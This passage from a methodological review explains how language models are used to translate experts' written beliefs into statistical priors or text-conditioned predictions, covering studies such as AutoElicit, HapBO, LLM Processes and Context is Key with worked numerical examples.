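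His remedy is to put the background knowledge into a text, Z, of a few pages. It might contain rules for extrapolating trends, some general assumptions and guesses at important numbers. People do two things with it. They judge how plausible the text is, which gives Prior(Z). They also take it as true and predict the outcome y of a single case x, and a model f learns to imitate these predictions. A search then looks for the text that maximises

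$$\log \text{Prior}(Z) + \sum_{(x,y)} \log f(y \mid x, Z)$$

where the sum runs over the past cases. This is Bayes' rule in logarithms, with a page of writing in place of θ.

Suppose the past cases are patients who took up to 50 mg. "The effect levels off near 50 mg" and "the effect keeps rising" predict their outcomes equally well, so the records don't favor either statement. If the physician finds the first statement nine times as plausible, its log score is higher by ln 9, or about 2.2, and the model predicts that 100 mg will work about as well as 50 mg. If the records also included patients on 100 mg, and their outcomes were 100 times as probable under the second statement, its log score would gain ln 100, or about 4.6, relative to the first, which would outweigh her judgment.

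A written account can also state uncertainty. Christiano gives the example that R0, the average number of people whom one infected person infects, is "uniform between 2 and 3". An expert can include quartiles in her account, so it carries less information than quantiles only if she omits the numbers or the reader mishandles them.

Christiano presents this as a proposal with serious open problems, and the post reports no experiment. Finding the best text could be much harder than training a network directly. The predictions would also be only as good as those of a person who had read a few pages, rather than someone who had practised on the data for years. For larger problems, he suggests texts far too long for anyone to read, with AI systems helping people to judge them. In later comments he was less optimistic about compressing so much knowledge, and thought a text able to compete with a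 neural network might have to closely resemble the network's weights.

A drug trial needs only a short text, so these problems matter less there. But the physician would have to judge a whole page at once. If the page makes twenty independent claims and she is 95% sure of each, the chance that all of them are true is about 36%, and few people would guess so low. Christiano suggests asking instead how many times more plausible one text is than another, as Pitcan does with response rates. The physician could then compare two pages that differ in a single claim, such as whether the effect levels off, and judge only that claim.

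## How is a written statement turned into an explicit prior?

Christiano's proposal leaves the expert's knowledge as text, which a person or a model must reread for every prediction. An analyst who wants to inspect a prior before using any data needs a distribution. The simplest way to get one is to give the expert's sentences to a language model and ask for the name and parameters of a distribution. The answer combines what the expert wrote with numbers that the model filled in, and a formula such as Beta(6,14) doesn't show which parts came from the expert.

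### Translating one belief at a time

Huang (2025), in *LLM-BI*, tried turning written statements into priors for a straight-line model whose unknowns were the intercept, the slope and the size of the random error. Huang prompted Google's Gemini 2.5 to act as an expert statistician, gave it one belief in plain English and offered four kinds of distribution (normal, half-normal, uniform and exponential). Gemini had to answer in a fixed format that statistical software could read.

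| Quantity | Belief, in short | Prior the model returned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intercept | Probably around 0, but could reasonably be as low as −25 or as high as 25 | Normal, mean 0, standard deviation 12.5 |
| Slope | Positive, best guess 1.5 or 2, very unlikely to exceed 10 | Normal, mean 2, standard deviation 1 |
| Random error | Positive, around 15 seems plausible | Half-normal, scale 15 |

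The prior for the intercept is sensible. The range from −25 to 25 covers two standard deviations on each side, so "reasonably" became a probability of about 95%. But the user never gave a probability, and if they meant 80%, the standard deviation should have been 19.5 instead of 12.5.

The other two priors match the statement less well. The prior for the slope puts the probability of values above 10 below one in a trillion, far lower than what people mean by "very unlikely". The half-normal distribution is the right half of a bell curve centred on zero, so this prior makes zero the most likely size of the error and gives a 26% chance that it is below 5. No distribution on the list could both exclude negative values and peak at 15, so the prompt caused part of this mismatch. The simplest prompt in *Distribird* (2026), a system that designs priors from scientific literature, also offers a fixed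 list of distributions, but it lets the model return a wide distribution marked as uninformative when it has no useful knowledge. A translation prompt could offer the same option for anything the expert didn't mention.

The same stated belief can produce different priors. When Huang repeated the request for the slope, Gemini chose an exponential distribution with a mean of 2. Huang considers this appropriate too, and it does exclude negative slopes, but it gives an 8% chance that the slope is above 5, compared with 0.1% under the normal prior. In a second experiment, Huang put nearly the same beliefs into one description and asked for the whole statistical model. Gemini wrote the equation of the line correctly, but this time it gave the intercept a uniform distribution, which rules out values below −25 or above 25.

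Huang's test used 100 data points, too many to show whether such differences matter. The estimated slope was 1.83 with the model's normal prior, 1.82 with the exponential one and 1.83 with Huang's hand-chosen, nearly flat prior. The true value was 1.8. The data had nearly 400 times the weight of the normal prior, so almost any reasonable prior would have given a similar estimate. Huang acknowledges that priors should matter more when data are scarce.

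### How many coin tosses is "quite confident" worth?

In *LLM-Prior*, Huang (2025) had Gemini turn a short statement about a coin's chance of landing heads into the two parameters of a beta distribution. Huang then updated each prior on only ten tosses, eight of them heads.

| Statement, in short | Prior | Worth | Mean after 8 heads in 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No information, any bias is equally likely | Beta(1,1) | 2 tosses | 0.75 |
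| Believed to be fair, quite confident | Beta(5,5) | 10 tosses | 0.65 |
| Strongly biased towards heads, very certain | Beta(18,2) | 20 tosses | 0.87 |

The model got the direction right every time, but its weights are harder to defend. Beta(5,5) gives a 53% chance that the coin's true rate of heads is below 40% or above 60%, and few people would describe that as being quite confident the coin is fair. The statement contained no number, so the weight of ten tosses came entirely from the model. A program could help the user notice a wrong weight by saying, "Your opinion will count as much as ten tosses," the same step that helped the clinicians at the polyarteritis meeting.

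Huang also had the model translate two weak, opposing hunches. A slight suspicion of heads became Beta(1.6, 1.4), and a slight tendency to tails became Beta(1.5, 2.0). A logarithmic pool with equal weights combined them into Beta(1.55, 1.70). The pooled prior's standard deviation, 0.242, lies between theirs (0.249 and 0.233), although Huang describes it as a little wider than either prior and so a proper expression of their joint uncertainty. Logarithmic pooling of beta distributions averages their parameters, so disagreement between the experts doesn't lower the weight of the pooled prior.

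A single-peaked curve can't express every belief, so in Huang's general design the model writes the parameters of a mixture of normal distributions. The program then enforces the rules for a valid distribution, such as weights that add up to one. Huang tried this on the waiting time between eruptions of the Old Faithful geyser. In the description, shorter waits centred around 55 minutes and were slightly less common than longer ones, which centred close to 80, and both had "moderate" variability. The model returned peaks at exactly 55 and 80 minutes, with weights of 40% and 60% and a standard deviation of 6 minutes each.

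The two peaks came from the text, while the model supplied the weights and the 6 minutes. These values are plausible, but the model may have drawn on its training data as well as on the word "moderate", because Old Faithful is a standard example in statistics. It would not have such data for an expert's statement about a new drug.

### A hundred versions of one question

Huang noticed that repeated calls gave slightly different answers and suggested varying the prompt to measure this uncertainty. Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2025), in *AutoElicit*, do so systematically. They want a prior for each coefficient of a linear or logistic regression, and they get it in four steps:

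1. The analyst describes the task, the outcome and the predictors, which the analyst usually rescales to a standard deviation of 1.
2. A language model rephrases both halves of the description, the role it should play and the request itself, ten times each. Combining the versions gives 100 ways of asking the same question.
3. For each version, the model returns a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every coefficient.
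4. The program mixes the 100 normal distributions for each coefficient into one prior.

In symbols, the prior for a coefficient θ is

$$p(\theta) = \sum_{k=1}^{100} \pi_k\, N(\theta \mid \mu_k, \sigma_k^2)$$

where the weights πₖ are random and add up to one. The variance of this mixture is the average of the 100 variances plus the variance of the 100 means. If the answers agree, the mixture is hardly wider than a single answer. If they conflict, it becomes wider or gets two peaks, as happened for one predictor of breast cancer. The rephrasing therefore protects against accidents of wording, but not against a mistake that the model makes every time.

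Using 49 descriptions instead of 100 noticeably changed the shape of the priors, but even 16 descriptions gave about the same predictive accuracy on nearly all tasks. The priors for all six datasets cost $0.41 with GPT-3.5-turbo and $7.56 with GPT-4-turbo.

*LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction* also prompts the model repeatedly, but requests one plausible set of coefficients each time instead of an average, so the spread of the answers can represent the model's uncertainty. The prompt specifies coefficients in the predictors' ordinary units and gives each predictor's median and typical range. Ordinary units suit experts better than standardized ones, because a nurse can say what one more waking per night implies but not what one more standard deviation does.

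### What the model supplied on its own

Capstick and colleagues first tested their method without an expert. They used GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4-turbo and a compressed version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, all far behind current models. They compared the method with a prior that had mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every coefficient, which they call uninformative. They trained each regression on up to 50 cases and tested it on other cases.

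On each of four public medical datasets, at least one of the three models produced a better prior than the uninformative one, but it wasn't always the same model. For heart disease, GPT-3.5-turbo mostly returned the uninformative prior itself, while the other two did considerably better. For diabetes, both OpenAI models helped and DeepSeek did worse. For hypothyroidism, GPT-4-turbo's prior helped when there were few cases, but it was so narrow that the regression couldn't learn properly from additional cases. An analyst doesn't know in advance which model will do best, so Capstick and colleagues suggest choosing by the Bayes factor, which compares how probable the observed data are under each prior.

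Another weakness of testing on public datasets is that the model may have seen them in training. GPT-3.5-turbo could recite the first rows of the heart disease and breast cancer files exactly. Capstick and colleagues think memorised rows had little influence, because the model couldn't complete randomly chosen rows and the prompt contained only a description and the names of the predictors. The model may still have read published analyses of the same data.

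Their private dataset avoids this problem. It comes from a study of people with dementia who have motion sensors in their homes and sleep mats on their beds. The task is to use ten measures of activity and physiology to predict whether a person has a urinary tract infection. There are 371 labelled days from 78 people, and each label required a urine sample and a health professional's analysis. The priors from all three models beat the uninformative prior at every training size. They reached the uninformative prior's best accuracy after about 15 labels, which corresponds to roughly 220 fewer days of collecting samples. The 220 days is calculated from the number of labels rather than observed, because the regressions weren't trained on the earliest labels.

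The gain is real, but the predictions were still poor. Average accuracy with GPT-3.5-turbo's prior stayed below 70% even with 50 labels. About 73% of the labelled days were free of infection, so always predicting no infection would have been more accurate, though useless to a nurse.

All these priors came from the models' training, so they are evidence about a language model as the expert, not as a translator of an expert's statements. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026) audits such priors, partly by hiding the predictors' names from the model.

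### What the expert's sentences added

Capstick and colleagues then added three statements to the infection prompt, saying that people who have had more infections are more likely to get another, and that people with an infection wake more at night and use the bathroom more. GPT-3.5-turbo's priors for all three coefficients moved upward. In the table, the odds ratio is the factor by which the odds of an infection change when the predictor increases by one standard deviation.

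| Predictor | Median coefficient without the statements | Median coefficient with them | Odds ratio without them | Odds ratio with them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bathroom use | 0.25 | 0.30 | 1.28 | 1.35 |
| Waking at night | 0.20 | 0.39 | 1.22 | 1.48 |
| Previous infections | 0.42 | 0.54 | 1.52 | 1.72 |

The regression's accuracy improved only slightly. Capstick and colleagues explain that the model already had the right direction for all three predictors, so further information could add little.

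The statements gave the direction of each effect but not its size. The coefficient for waking at night nearly doubled while the one for bathroom use rose by a fifth, although the prompt described both in much the same way. The size of each shift therefore came from the model. This isn't necessarily wrong, since a person who mentions a predictor probably considers it important, but an analyst shouldn't report 0.39 as the expert's estimate.

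The research team acted as its own expert. The three statements cite the team's earlier paper on the same monitoring programme, which is also the source of the infection labels, so the statements may partly describe the data that the test was supposed to predict.

A better test of translation uses a task about which the model's training data contains no information. Capstick and colleagues generated artificial data with unnamed predictors, in which the outcome is 2 times the first predictor, minus the second, plus the third. They then gave GPT-3.5-turbo increasingly detailed descriptions of the equation.

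| What the prompt disclosed | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| The relationship is linear | The prior was worse than the uninformative one |
| The effect of the first predictor | Median of 2 for the first coefficient and 0 for the others |
| The effects of the first two predictors | Medians of 2, −1 and 0 |
| All three effects | Medians of 2, −1 and 1 |

The second step brought the largest improvement, cutting the prediction error by a factor of about 100. When GPT-3.5-turbo was given the complete equation, the prediction error with its prior was about a tenth of the error with the uninformative prior after five cases, but the advantage was gone by 20 cases. The model reliably copied numbers from a sentence into a distribution and left undescribed coefficients near zero.

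In the first row, the model was told only that the relationship was linear, yet it typically gave the first coefficient a narrow prior, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.12. The true value of 2 is more than 12 standard deviations from that mean. Asking 100 versions of the question didn't help, because the model gave similar answers to all of them. If an expert's text doesn't mention a quantity, the model may fill the gap with a confident guess.

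### A vocabulary that a program compiles

Separate normal priors on the coefficients of an ordinary linear regression can't express the physician's statement that the drug's effect levels off near 50 mg and that the drug doesn't work without the enzyme, because the regression can't represent a plateau or an exception. In HapBO, the system by Giroux and colleagues, a language model translates such statements into a vocabulary of shapes, and an ordinary program builds the prior from those shapes.

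HapBO searches for the best setting of something, such as a dose or an electrode, so the result is a belief about where that setting lies. The program expresses this belief as a function π(x) that gives every possible setting x a plausibility from 0 to 1. The function isn't a probability distribution, and the search doesn't update it by Bayes' rule, but the expert can inspect it as a map before the search begins.

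The vocabulary has terms for a single peak, a trend that may level off at a given point, a threshold, a repeating pattern, a trade-off between two settings, a shape that applies only under a certain condition, and a region to avoid. For the physician's sentence, the model could write a rising trend with a bend at 50 mg and a condition for the enzyme. It must also give each belief a weight between 0 and 1.

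The program rejects any word that isn't in the vocabulary and sends the error back to the model, which has up to four chances to correct it. The program then draws each shape, multiplies it by its weight, adds the shapes to a low baseline, subtracts the regions to avoid and rescales the total to run from 0 to 1. Suppose the map contains only the trend, with a weight of 0.8 and a baseline of 0.1. The total is 0.1 at a dose of zero, 0.5 at 25 mg and 0.9 from 50 mg upward, which rescales to 0, 0.5 and 1. Any other positive weight would give the same map, because weights matter only when the map combines several beliefs.

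The same document always produces the same map, so the differences between calls that Huang saw can only arise when the model writes the document. Anyone who disagrees with the map can look up which line caused it.

Giroux and colleagues measured how much that first step loses. They wrote a formula to represent an expert's belief, had a language model (Qwen3.5-122B) translate it into the vocabulary, and compared the resulting map with the formula. On four test problems with 6 to 15 settings each, the average correlation between the two was only 0.38, even with formulas that closely resembled the truth. The translation mostly preserved the location of the best point, where the map's average plausibility was 0.90, but lost much of the surrounding shape.

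Four newer Claude models translated the formulas more faithfully, but the search results barely changed. The remaining gap to the best possible result was 0.044 to 0.048 with any of the five models, compared with 0.228 without a prior. A rough translation was enough because a prior for a search mainly has to indicate where to look. A prior for a response rate also needs the right spread, so a rough translation wouldn't be enough there.

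### What a wrong belief can cost

At each step, an ordinary search of this kind fits a statistical model to the results so far and gives every untried setting a score A(x) for how much it promises to improve on the best result. It then tries the setting with the highest score. HapBO multiplies the score by

$$M(x) = (1-\alpha) + \alpha\,\pi(x)$$

where α is the trust in the belief, between 0.1 and 0.9. With α at 0.5, a setting that the expert considers hopeless keeps half of its score, and one that she considers ideal keeps all of it.

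Suppose a search for the dose with the largest effect gives 25 mg a score of 10 and 60 mg a score of 9. The physician's map gives these doses plausibilities of 0.5 and 1, so with α at 0.5 the multipliers are 0.75 and 1. The adjusted scores are 7.5 and 9, and the search tries 60 mg. If disappointing results at nearby doses lower the score of 60 mg to 7, the search tries 25 mg instead, because its adjusted score is still 7.5. New data can therefore change which dose is chosen even though the physician's map stays the same.

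The harm is limited because M(x) always lies between 1−α and 1. The setting with the best original score keeps at least 1−α of that score after adjustment, and no setting's score increases, so the setting the search picks must have an original score at least 1−α times the best. With α at its maximum of 0.9, the search never picks a setting whose original score is less than a tenth of the best. Methods that use an expert's belief to exclude regions from the search lack this protection because they can never return to those regions.

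The program sets α by multiplying the document's overall confidence, which the model chooses from five levels, by a factor that depends on the source of the beliefs. The factor is 1 for what the expert stated, 0.65 for the model's knowledge of the field and 0.4 for its default guesses.

| Source of all the beliefs | α at medium confidence | Worst-case factor | α at very high confidence | Worst-case factor |
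| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expert | 0.50 | 2.0 | 0.90 | 10 |
| Model's knowledge of the field | 0.33 | 1.5 | 0.59 | 2.4 |
| Model's default guess | 0.20 | 1.3 | 0.36 | 1.6 |

For measurements without noise, Giroux and colleagues prove that a wrong belief raises the theoretical limit on how far the search can end up from the best result by a factor of at most 1/(1−α). The increase depends only on the plausibility the map gives the best setting. If that plausibility is 1, the limit doesn't change, however wrong the map is elsewhere.

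With noisy measurements, the protection is weaker. Suppose one treatment has a true value of 1 and another 0.8, and the expert wrongly considers the better one hopeless. With α at 0.5, their adjusted values are 0.5 and 0.8. Under a common scoring rule, the search will choose the worse treatment nearly every time, so the total loss keeps growing. Giroux and colleagues accept this because they judge a search by the best setting it finds. In a trial where each attempt involves a patient, the total loss matters, and trust in the expert's belief would have to fade over time.

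They also tested wrong beliefs on 40 tasks of tuning machine learning programs. With sensible beliefs from the language model, the average gap to the best result was 0.0026, compared with 0.0092 for the same search without a prior, and any α from 0.1 to 0.9 worked about equally well. When they replaced the beliefs with a peak at the worst possible setting, the search started badly and then recovered, and a higher α hurt it more. On these tasks, a low α therefore performed about as well as a high one when the belief was good and much better when it was bad.

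### One sentence about the motor cortex

The tuning tasks tested the model's own knowledge, which is extensive in that field. The search over the rats' motor cortex, which allowed only 12 attempts, is different. Besides a prior from the model alone and one that included an expert's sentence, Giroux and colleagues tested a third, based on earlier recordings:

| Information | Who supplied the knowledge | Result |
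| --- | --- | --- |
| A description of the task | The language model | No better than a search without a prior |
| The same, plus one expert's sentence | Mostly the expert | Under half the attempts to match the other search's final result |
| A summary of data from 17 other animals | Earlier experiments | Under half the attempts |

The expert said that the top row and the two outer columns of electrodes are usually the most effective. This statement contains no numbers, but the saving from using it was in the same range as the saving from using data on 17 animals.

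In a separate check, Giroux and colleagues asked the model to name the best electrode directly, and the electrodes it named did worse than the average one. This suggests that the model added little knowledge of the cortex. Its contribution was to turn "usually" and "most effective" into shapes, weights and a level of confidence.

The comparison has two weaknesses. The program gave the expert's beliefs a higher α than the model's, so the two searches differed in trust as well as in knowledge. But more trust in a wrong belief would have made the search worse, so the expert must have been right about something useful. The experiment also tested only one sentence from one expert, on 40 recordings from six rats.

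Together with the infection study, this result suggests that an expert's text is worth collecting when the model lacks the relevant knowledge. GPT-3.5-turbo already had the right signs for the three predictors of infection, and the statements barely improved its predictions. In the rat study, the model had no useful knowledge about the electrodes, and one sentence halved the work. An analyst can check this by generating a prior without the expert's text and showing it to her. If she agrees with it, her paragraph will probably add little.

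*What Should an LLM Know?* (2026) describes a study in which a language model generates statements about how a piece of software's settings affect its performance, and a specialist audits them before the search begins. Nine specialists with 2 to 30 years of experience took part. Each needed 6 to 10 exchanges over 5 to 17 days, so the work takes time even without a meeting. Correcting a list is easier than writing one, but the specialist may anchor on the model's claims, as Block and Harper's students did on the claims they were given. Asking the specialist to write her own statements first would avoid this.

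## How can a model predict from text without an explicit prior?

Every method in the previous section produces a prior that the analyst can inspect, but translating the expert's text into a prior can lose information. HapBO's language model, for example, mostly preserved the location of the best setting but lost much of the shape around it. Text-conditioned prediction skips the translation. The analyst gives a language model the expert's text and the data together and asks for a prediction. One prompt might contain the physician's sentence about the dose, the results from the first patients and the question "What is the effect at 70 mg?" Nobody writes down a prior, but the prediction still depends on the model's implicit prior.

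### Reading a distribution off a language model

A language model writes text in small pieces, assigning a probability to every possible next piece before it writes one. *LLM Processes* (Requeima, Bronskill and colleagues, 2024) uses these probabilities to get a full distribution for a number. Suppose the model is about to write the drug's effect in percentage points. It gives "1" a probability of 0.64 as the first digit, "8" a probability of 0.14 after the "1", and a decimal point a probability of nearly 1 after "18". The probability of an effect between 18 and 19 is then 0.64 × 0.14, or about 0.09. One more digit would split that range into ten narrower ones. Dividing a range's probability by its width gives the density in that range.

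Every number in the prompt ends with a marker, so the probability of 12 doesn't include the probabilities of 120 or 1,200. The analyst can also have the model answer 50 times and take quantiles of the answers. Requeima and colleagues found that this gives nearly the same distribution. Either way, the analyst doesn't have to choose a family such as the beta or log-normal. The result is a distribution over outcomes, like a prior predictive distribution, rather than over parameters such as θ.

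Requeima and colleagues first tested the method without any text, on points from 12 artificial functions. They compared it with a Gaussian process, a standard statistical method that puts a prior directly on curves. Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from 2023, gave the true values a higher probability than the Gaussian process did on 10 of the 12 functions. The researchers fitted the Gaussian process's length scale and noise level but used the same general-purpose prior for smooth curves for all 12, so a statistician who knew the type of function could have done better.

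### Separate answers or a chain of answers

An analyst usually needs predictions at several points. With D for the data, T for the text and x₁ to x_N for the points, the simplest method asks about each point separately and multiplies the results:

$$p(y_1,\dots,y_N) = \prod_{n=1}^{N} p(y_n \mid x_n, D, T)$$

The alternative is autoregressive, meaning that the model sees its own earlier answers before it gives the next one:

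$$p(y_1,\dots,y_N) = \prod_{n=1}^{N} p(y_n \mid y_1,\dots,y_{n-1}, x_1,\dots,x_n, D, T)$$

Like the physician's thirty separate quartiles, the first formula fails to link one dose to another. Suppose the model's distribution at each of the six doses from 50 to 100 mg has a standard deviation of 4.4 points, which matches her quartiles. If the six effects are independent, their average has a standard deviation of only 1.8 points. If the curve is flat over these doses, as she said, the six effects are equal and their average also has a standard deviation of 4.4 points. The second formula can represent this link, because a model that has just written 12 for 60 mg can then write a number close to 12 for 70 mg.

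The drawback is that the order of the questions can change the result. The first formula avoids this because a prior always defines a valid joint distribution. Under Beta(6,14), for example, the chance that the first patient responds and the second doesn't is 0.30 × 14/21, or 0.20, and the chance of the reverse is 0.70 × 6/21, also 0.20. A language model works out each factor in a separate step, so the two products may differ, and the second formula may define a different joint distribution for each order.

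Requeima and colleagues tested three models, and chained predictions beat separate ones in every order they tried. Ten random orders gave similar results, and starting with the points closest to the data worked best or about as well as a random order. They let the user choose between separate predictions, which form a valid statistical process, and chained predictions, which perform better.

Long chains of predictions are less reliable because each prediction becomes evidence for the next, so a bad one biases all the later ones. Biggs and Willis (2026), in *LLM Flow Processes for Text-Conditioned Regression*, had a language model extend a periodic curve with a rising trend. When they asked for 96 points, some chains diverged from the true curve, and at 256 points most did. The diverging chains often settled on a straight line that contradicted the data.

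### What the text changed

Requeima and colleagues gave Llama 3 70B the same two invented data points each time, changing only the description, and had it predict the next 50 values. When the description was daily temperatures in Montreal from January, about half of the predicted probability fell below zero. When the series started in May, the predictions moved above zero. For monthly rainfall in Singapore and San Diego, the curves followed each city's real seasons, although the typical prediction for San Diego stayed too close to the two data points. For a share price, the model predicted only positive values, and when the description included the price going to zero on day 30, the predictions went to zero then.

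These examples are illustrations without scores, but the experiment with house prices was scored. Requeima and colleagues showed a version of Mixtral ten American houses with their prices and asked it to price 20 others, and repeated this with ten random selections. They described each house either with a row of bare numbers or with the same numbers labelled, for example as "Living Space" and "Number of Bedrooms". Adding more bare numbers didn't improve the predictions, but adding more labelled numbers did.

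Ten houses are too few to estimate how much a bedroom adds to a house's price. The label lets the model use what it learned about houses in training, and it may have seen this dataset. The improvement therefore came from the model's knowledge rather than an expert's. In a drug trial, the drug's name could act as such a label, and the model might then use everything it has read about similar drugs, whether or not the physician thinks it relevant.

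### Forecasts that need the text

Williams, Ashok and colleagues (2024), in *Context is Key*, measured how well models use text in 71 forecasting tasks from fields such as energy, transport and retail. They wrote the text for each task by hand so that a model cannot forecast well from the numbers alone. In one task, the text identifies the series as the output of solar panels, which must fall to zero at night. In another, the text states that a cash machine will be inaccessible for some days, and the researchers changed the real series to match.

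The score compares 25 predicted curves with what happened. Errors in the period that the text is about count as much as errors in all other periods together, and a forecast that breaks a limit stated in the text gets a penalty. Lower scores are better. In the original test, Llama 3.1 405B did best, scoring 0.159 when it wrote its whole forecast in one reply. The text improved its score by 67%, which implies a score of about 0.48 without it. Chronos, a model that forecasts from numbers alone, scored 0.326, so the language model's advantage came from using the text.

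Some kinds of text helped much more than others. For tasks with information about the future, such as a planned closure, Llama scored 0.075 and Chronos 0.379. For tasks with information about causes, the scores were 0.398 and 0.460, so the text made little difference. The physician's claim about the enzyme is closer to information about causes.

A model with a good average rank can also make rare, very large errors. GPT-4o had the best average rank across tasks, but its overall score was only 0.274 because a few of its forecasts missed by more than five times the range of the true values. One of these failures came from a text that used scientific notation. An analyst with a single trial can't average out such an error.

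Chen, Stoffregen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenTSLM TeeMoE*, list the best scores as of 25 September 2026, along with scores for newer numerical models:

| System | Reads the text | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 0.108 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, correcting forecasts from Chronos | Yes | 0.110 |
| OpenTSLM TeeMoE | Yes | 0.115 |
| GPT-5.2, correcting forecasts from Chronos | Yes | 0.167 |
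| Llama 3.1 405B | Yes | 0.173 |
| Toto 2.0 | No | 0.333 |
| Chronos-2 | No | 0.358 |
| TimesFM-3 | No | 0.491 |

None of the five leaders uses one of the strongest models of late 2026, so the current limit is probably lower than 0.108. TeeMoE shows that size isn't essential, since it adds specially trained parts to a language model with 27 billion parameters, about a fifteenth as many as Llama 3.1 405B. The newer numerical models have not improved results on these tasks, as expected from the benchmark's design.

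The tasks were chosen because the text matters, so the scores measure how well models use good text, not how often an expert's text is good. *Dr-CiK* (2026) tests a harder case, where an AI agent has to gather the background itself. The text from the original tasks substantially improved a Gemini model's forecasts. The text the agent gathered gave only part of that improvement, so someone who already knows the relevant fact can still help.

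### Multiplying the text with a statistical process

Two of the top systems let a language model correct a numerical forecast. Ram, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026), in *TSFM Meets LLM*, reverse the roles. A small language model reads the text and makes several rough forecasts, and Chronos-2 takes their median and spread as two extra columns of data. Chronos-2 gives the rough forecast more weight when the spread is small. The average error was up to 12% lower than with the best numerical models or language models such as GPT-4o. An analyst can at least look at the two columns to see what the text contributed.

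Biggs and Willis combine the two sources by multiplying densities. One factor, p, is a neural network trained on artificial curves, most of them smooth or periodic, that produces a whole curve at once. The other, q, consists of the language model's separate predictions at each point, so no chain can run away:

$$\pi(y \mid T) \propto q(y \mid T)\, p(y)$$

A curve gets a high probability only if it is plausible under both factors. Suppose the process extrapolates a continued rise in the drug's effect and predicts 24 points at 100 mg, with a standard deviation of 4. The language model, given the text "levels off near 50 mg", predicts 18, also with a standard deviation of 4. If both distributions are normal, their product has a mean of 21 and a standard deviation of 2.8.

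The narrower spread is justified only if the two factors rest on different evidence. But both use the same trial data, so their product can count the data twice, as happens when multiplying the priors of two physicians who have treated the same patients. Biggs and Willis acknowledge this risk but saw no sign of it in their tests. They think this is because the language model contributes the meaning of the text and the process contributes the local shape of the curve.

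They tested the product with Qwen 3.6 27B on three problems with known answers. The table shows a score for the whole predicted distribution, where lower is better.

| Problem | Language model, separate answers | Language model, chained answers | Process alone | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Straight pieces with a sudden change | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| Periodic curve with a rising trend | 0.37 | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
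| Carbon dioxide measured at Mauna Loa | 0.62 | 1.52 | 0.74 | 0.56 |

The product did best on the second and third problems, though its lead over the separate answers on the third was within the margin of error. On the first problem, the chained answers reproduced the jump almost perfectly, but the product did not. The process's training data contained no jumps, which Biggs and Willis give as one reason the product fell short. Text can only reweight curves to which the process already gives some probability. If the process had learned only straight lines, no sentence from the physician could make it predict that the effect levels off.

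Moss, Astfalck and colleagues (2026), in *Conditioning Gaussian Processes on Almost Anything*, instead multiply the language model's density by that of a Gaussian process. The analyst chooses the Gaussian process's prior by stating how smooth and how variable the curves should be, so that half of the combination can be inspected. In their formula, the language model's factor depends only on the text, which avoids counting the data twice. They draw curves by starting from random noise and moving it step by step toward curves that fit the data and the text. Drawing 100 curves takes less than two seconds.

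Moss and colleagues present the use of text as a proof of concept and show example curves but no scores. They assume that the prior and the text are broadly compatible, so the samples may be poor if the prior gives almost no probability to curves that match the text. They also fit the smoothness to the data alone, which biases the result when the text is very informative. Their guarantee of sampling accuracy is weak for language models, although the examples look sensible.

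### Learning to read from many past problems

General-purpose language models are trained on ordinary text. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2024), in *Towards Automated Knowledge Integration From Human-Interpretable Representations*, instead train a smaller network only to turn a statement into predictions. The network learns which curves go with which statements from many past problems, each with its own data and written statement. They call this informed meta-learning. For a rare disease, the past problems could be common diseases, which have plentiful records and textbook descriptions of their symptoms.

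They prove that adding a true statement can't make the predictions worse on average if the network has learned the exact distribution. They also show cases where a network trained on too few problems does worse with a statement than without one.

In one of their tests, the network had to predict the temperature over a day from a few early readings. It also received either the day's minimum and maximum or a two-sentence weather forecast. The table shows how much each addition improved the predictions, measured by the probability they gave to the true temperatures.

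| Readings seen | Gain from the minimum and maximum | Gain from two sentences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 64% | 61% |
| 1 | 21% | 17% |
| 5 | 11% | 14% |
| 10 | 4% | 1% |
| 15 | 0.6% | 0.1% |

The sentences helped about as much as the two numbers, and both mattered only while data were scarce. However, GPT-4 had written the forecasts from the day's actual temperatures, so they were more reliable than any expert's would be. Unlike curves drawn from a truncated prior, the predicted curves also sometimes exceeded the stated maximum, because the network learns only approximately what a maximum means.

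In a second test, the network had to recognise bird species it had not seen in training. Without any example pictures, a written description of each of five species raised its accuracy from the 20% expected by chance to 50%. With one picture per species, the description raised accuracy from 82% to 85%, and with ten pictures it made almost no difference.

### A thousand models from one description

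The methods so far produce predictions without a formal model. Domke (2025), in *Large Language Bayes*, has a language model write the formal model, priors included, but doesn't rely on any single version. The user describes the problem, the data and the quantity of interest in plain language. Llama 3.3 70B then writes 1,024 programs in Stan, and the computer fits each one that runs. With z for the quantity of interest, x for the data and m₁ to m_K for the programs, the final answer is

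$$p(z \mid x, T) \approx \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, p(z \mid x, m_k), \qquad w_k \propto p(x \mid m_k)$$

The weight of each program is proportional to how probable it made the data, which is the quantity that the Bayes factor compares.

Suppose the physician writes that "about 30% of patients will respond", and half of the programs turn this into Beta(6,14) and half into Beta(60,140). If 12 of 20 patients then respond, that result is about 3.5 times as probable under the first prior as under the second, so the first gets 78% of the weight. The posterior mean is about 0.42, compared with 0.45 and 0.33 for the two priors alone. Using the data to weight the two interpretations of her sentence has a disadvantage, because a physician who meant to express high confidence loses influence when the data contradict her.

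Domke tried three descriptions of a coin that had landed heads 14 times in 20 tosses. In the first, the user was almost sure that it was a standard penny. In the second, the user hadn't looked closely, and in the third, the coin was visibly bent in an unknown direction. The three final distributions appear to reflect these differences, and in each case the weight was spread across many programs.

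In one problem, it had rained on 8 of 22 days, including the last three. Many programs treated the days as independent and predicted about a 36% chance of rain. Others used the fact that neighbouring days tend to be alike and predicted about 67%. The unweighted average of the predictions was 57%, while the weighted average was 79% because one program that tracked patterns over several days got most of the weight.

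For the coin problem, 83–97% of the programs ran, but only about 1% did for a harder problem about gold in a rod, for which Domke had to generate 16,384 programs. For the harder problems, one program or a few got nearly all the weight, because small advantages multiply. If one program makes each observation 1.3 times as probable as another does, it gets 190 times the weight after 20 independent observations, even if both are wrong.

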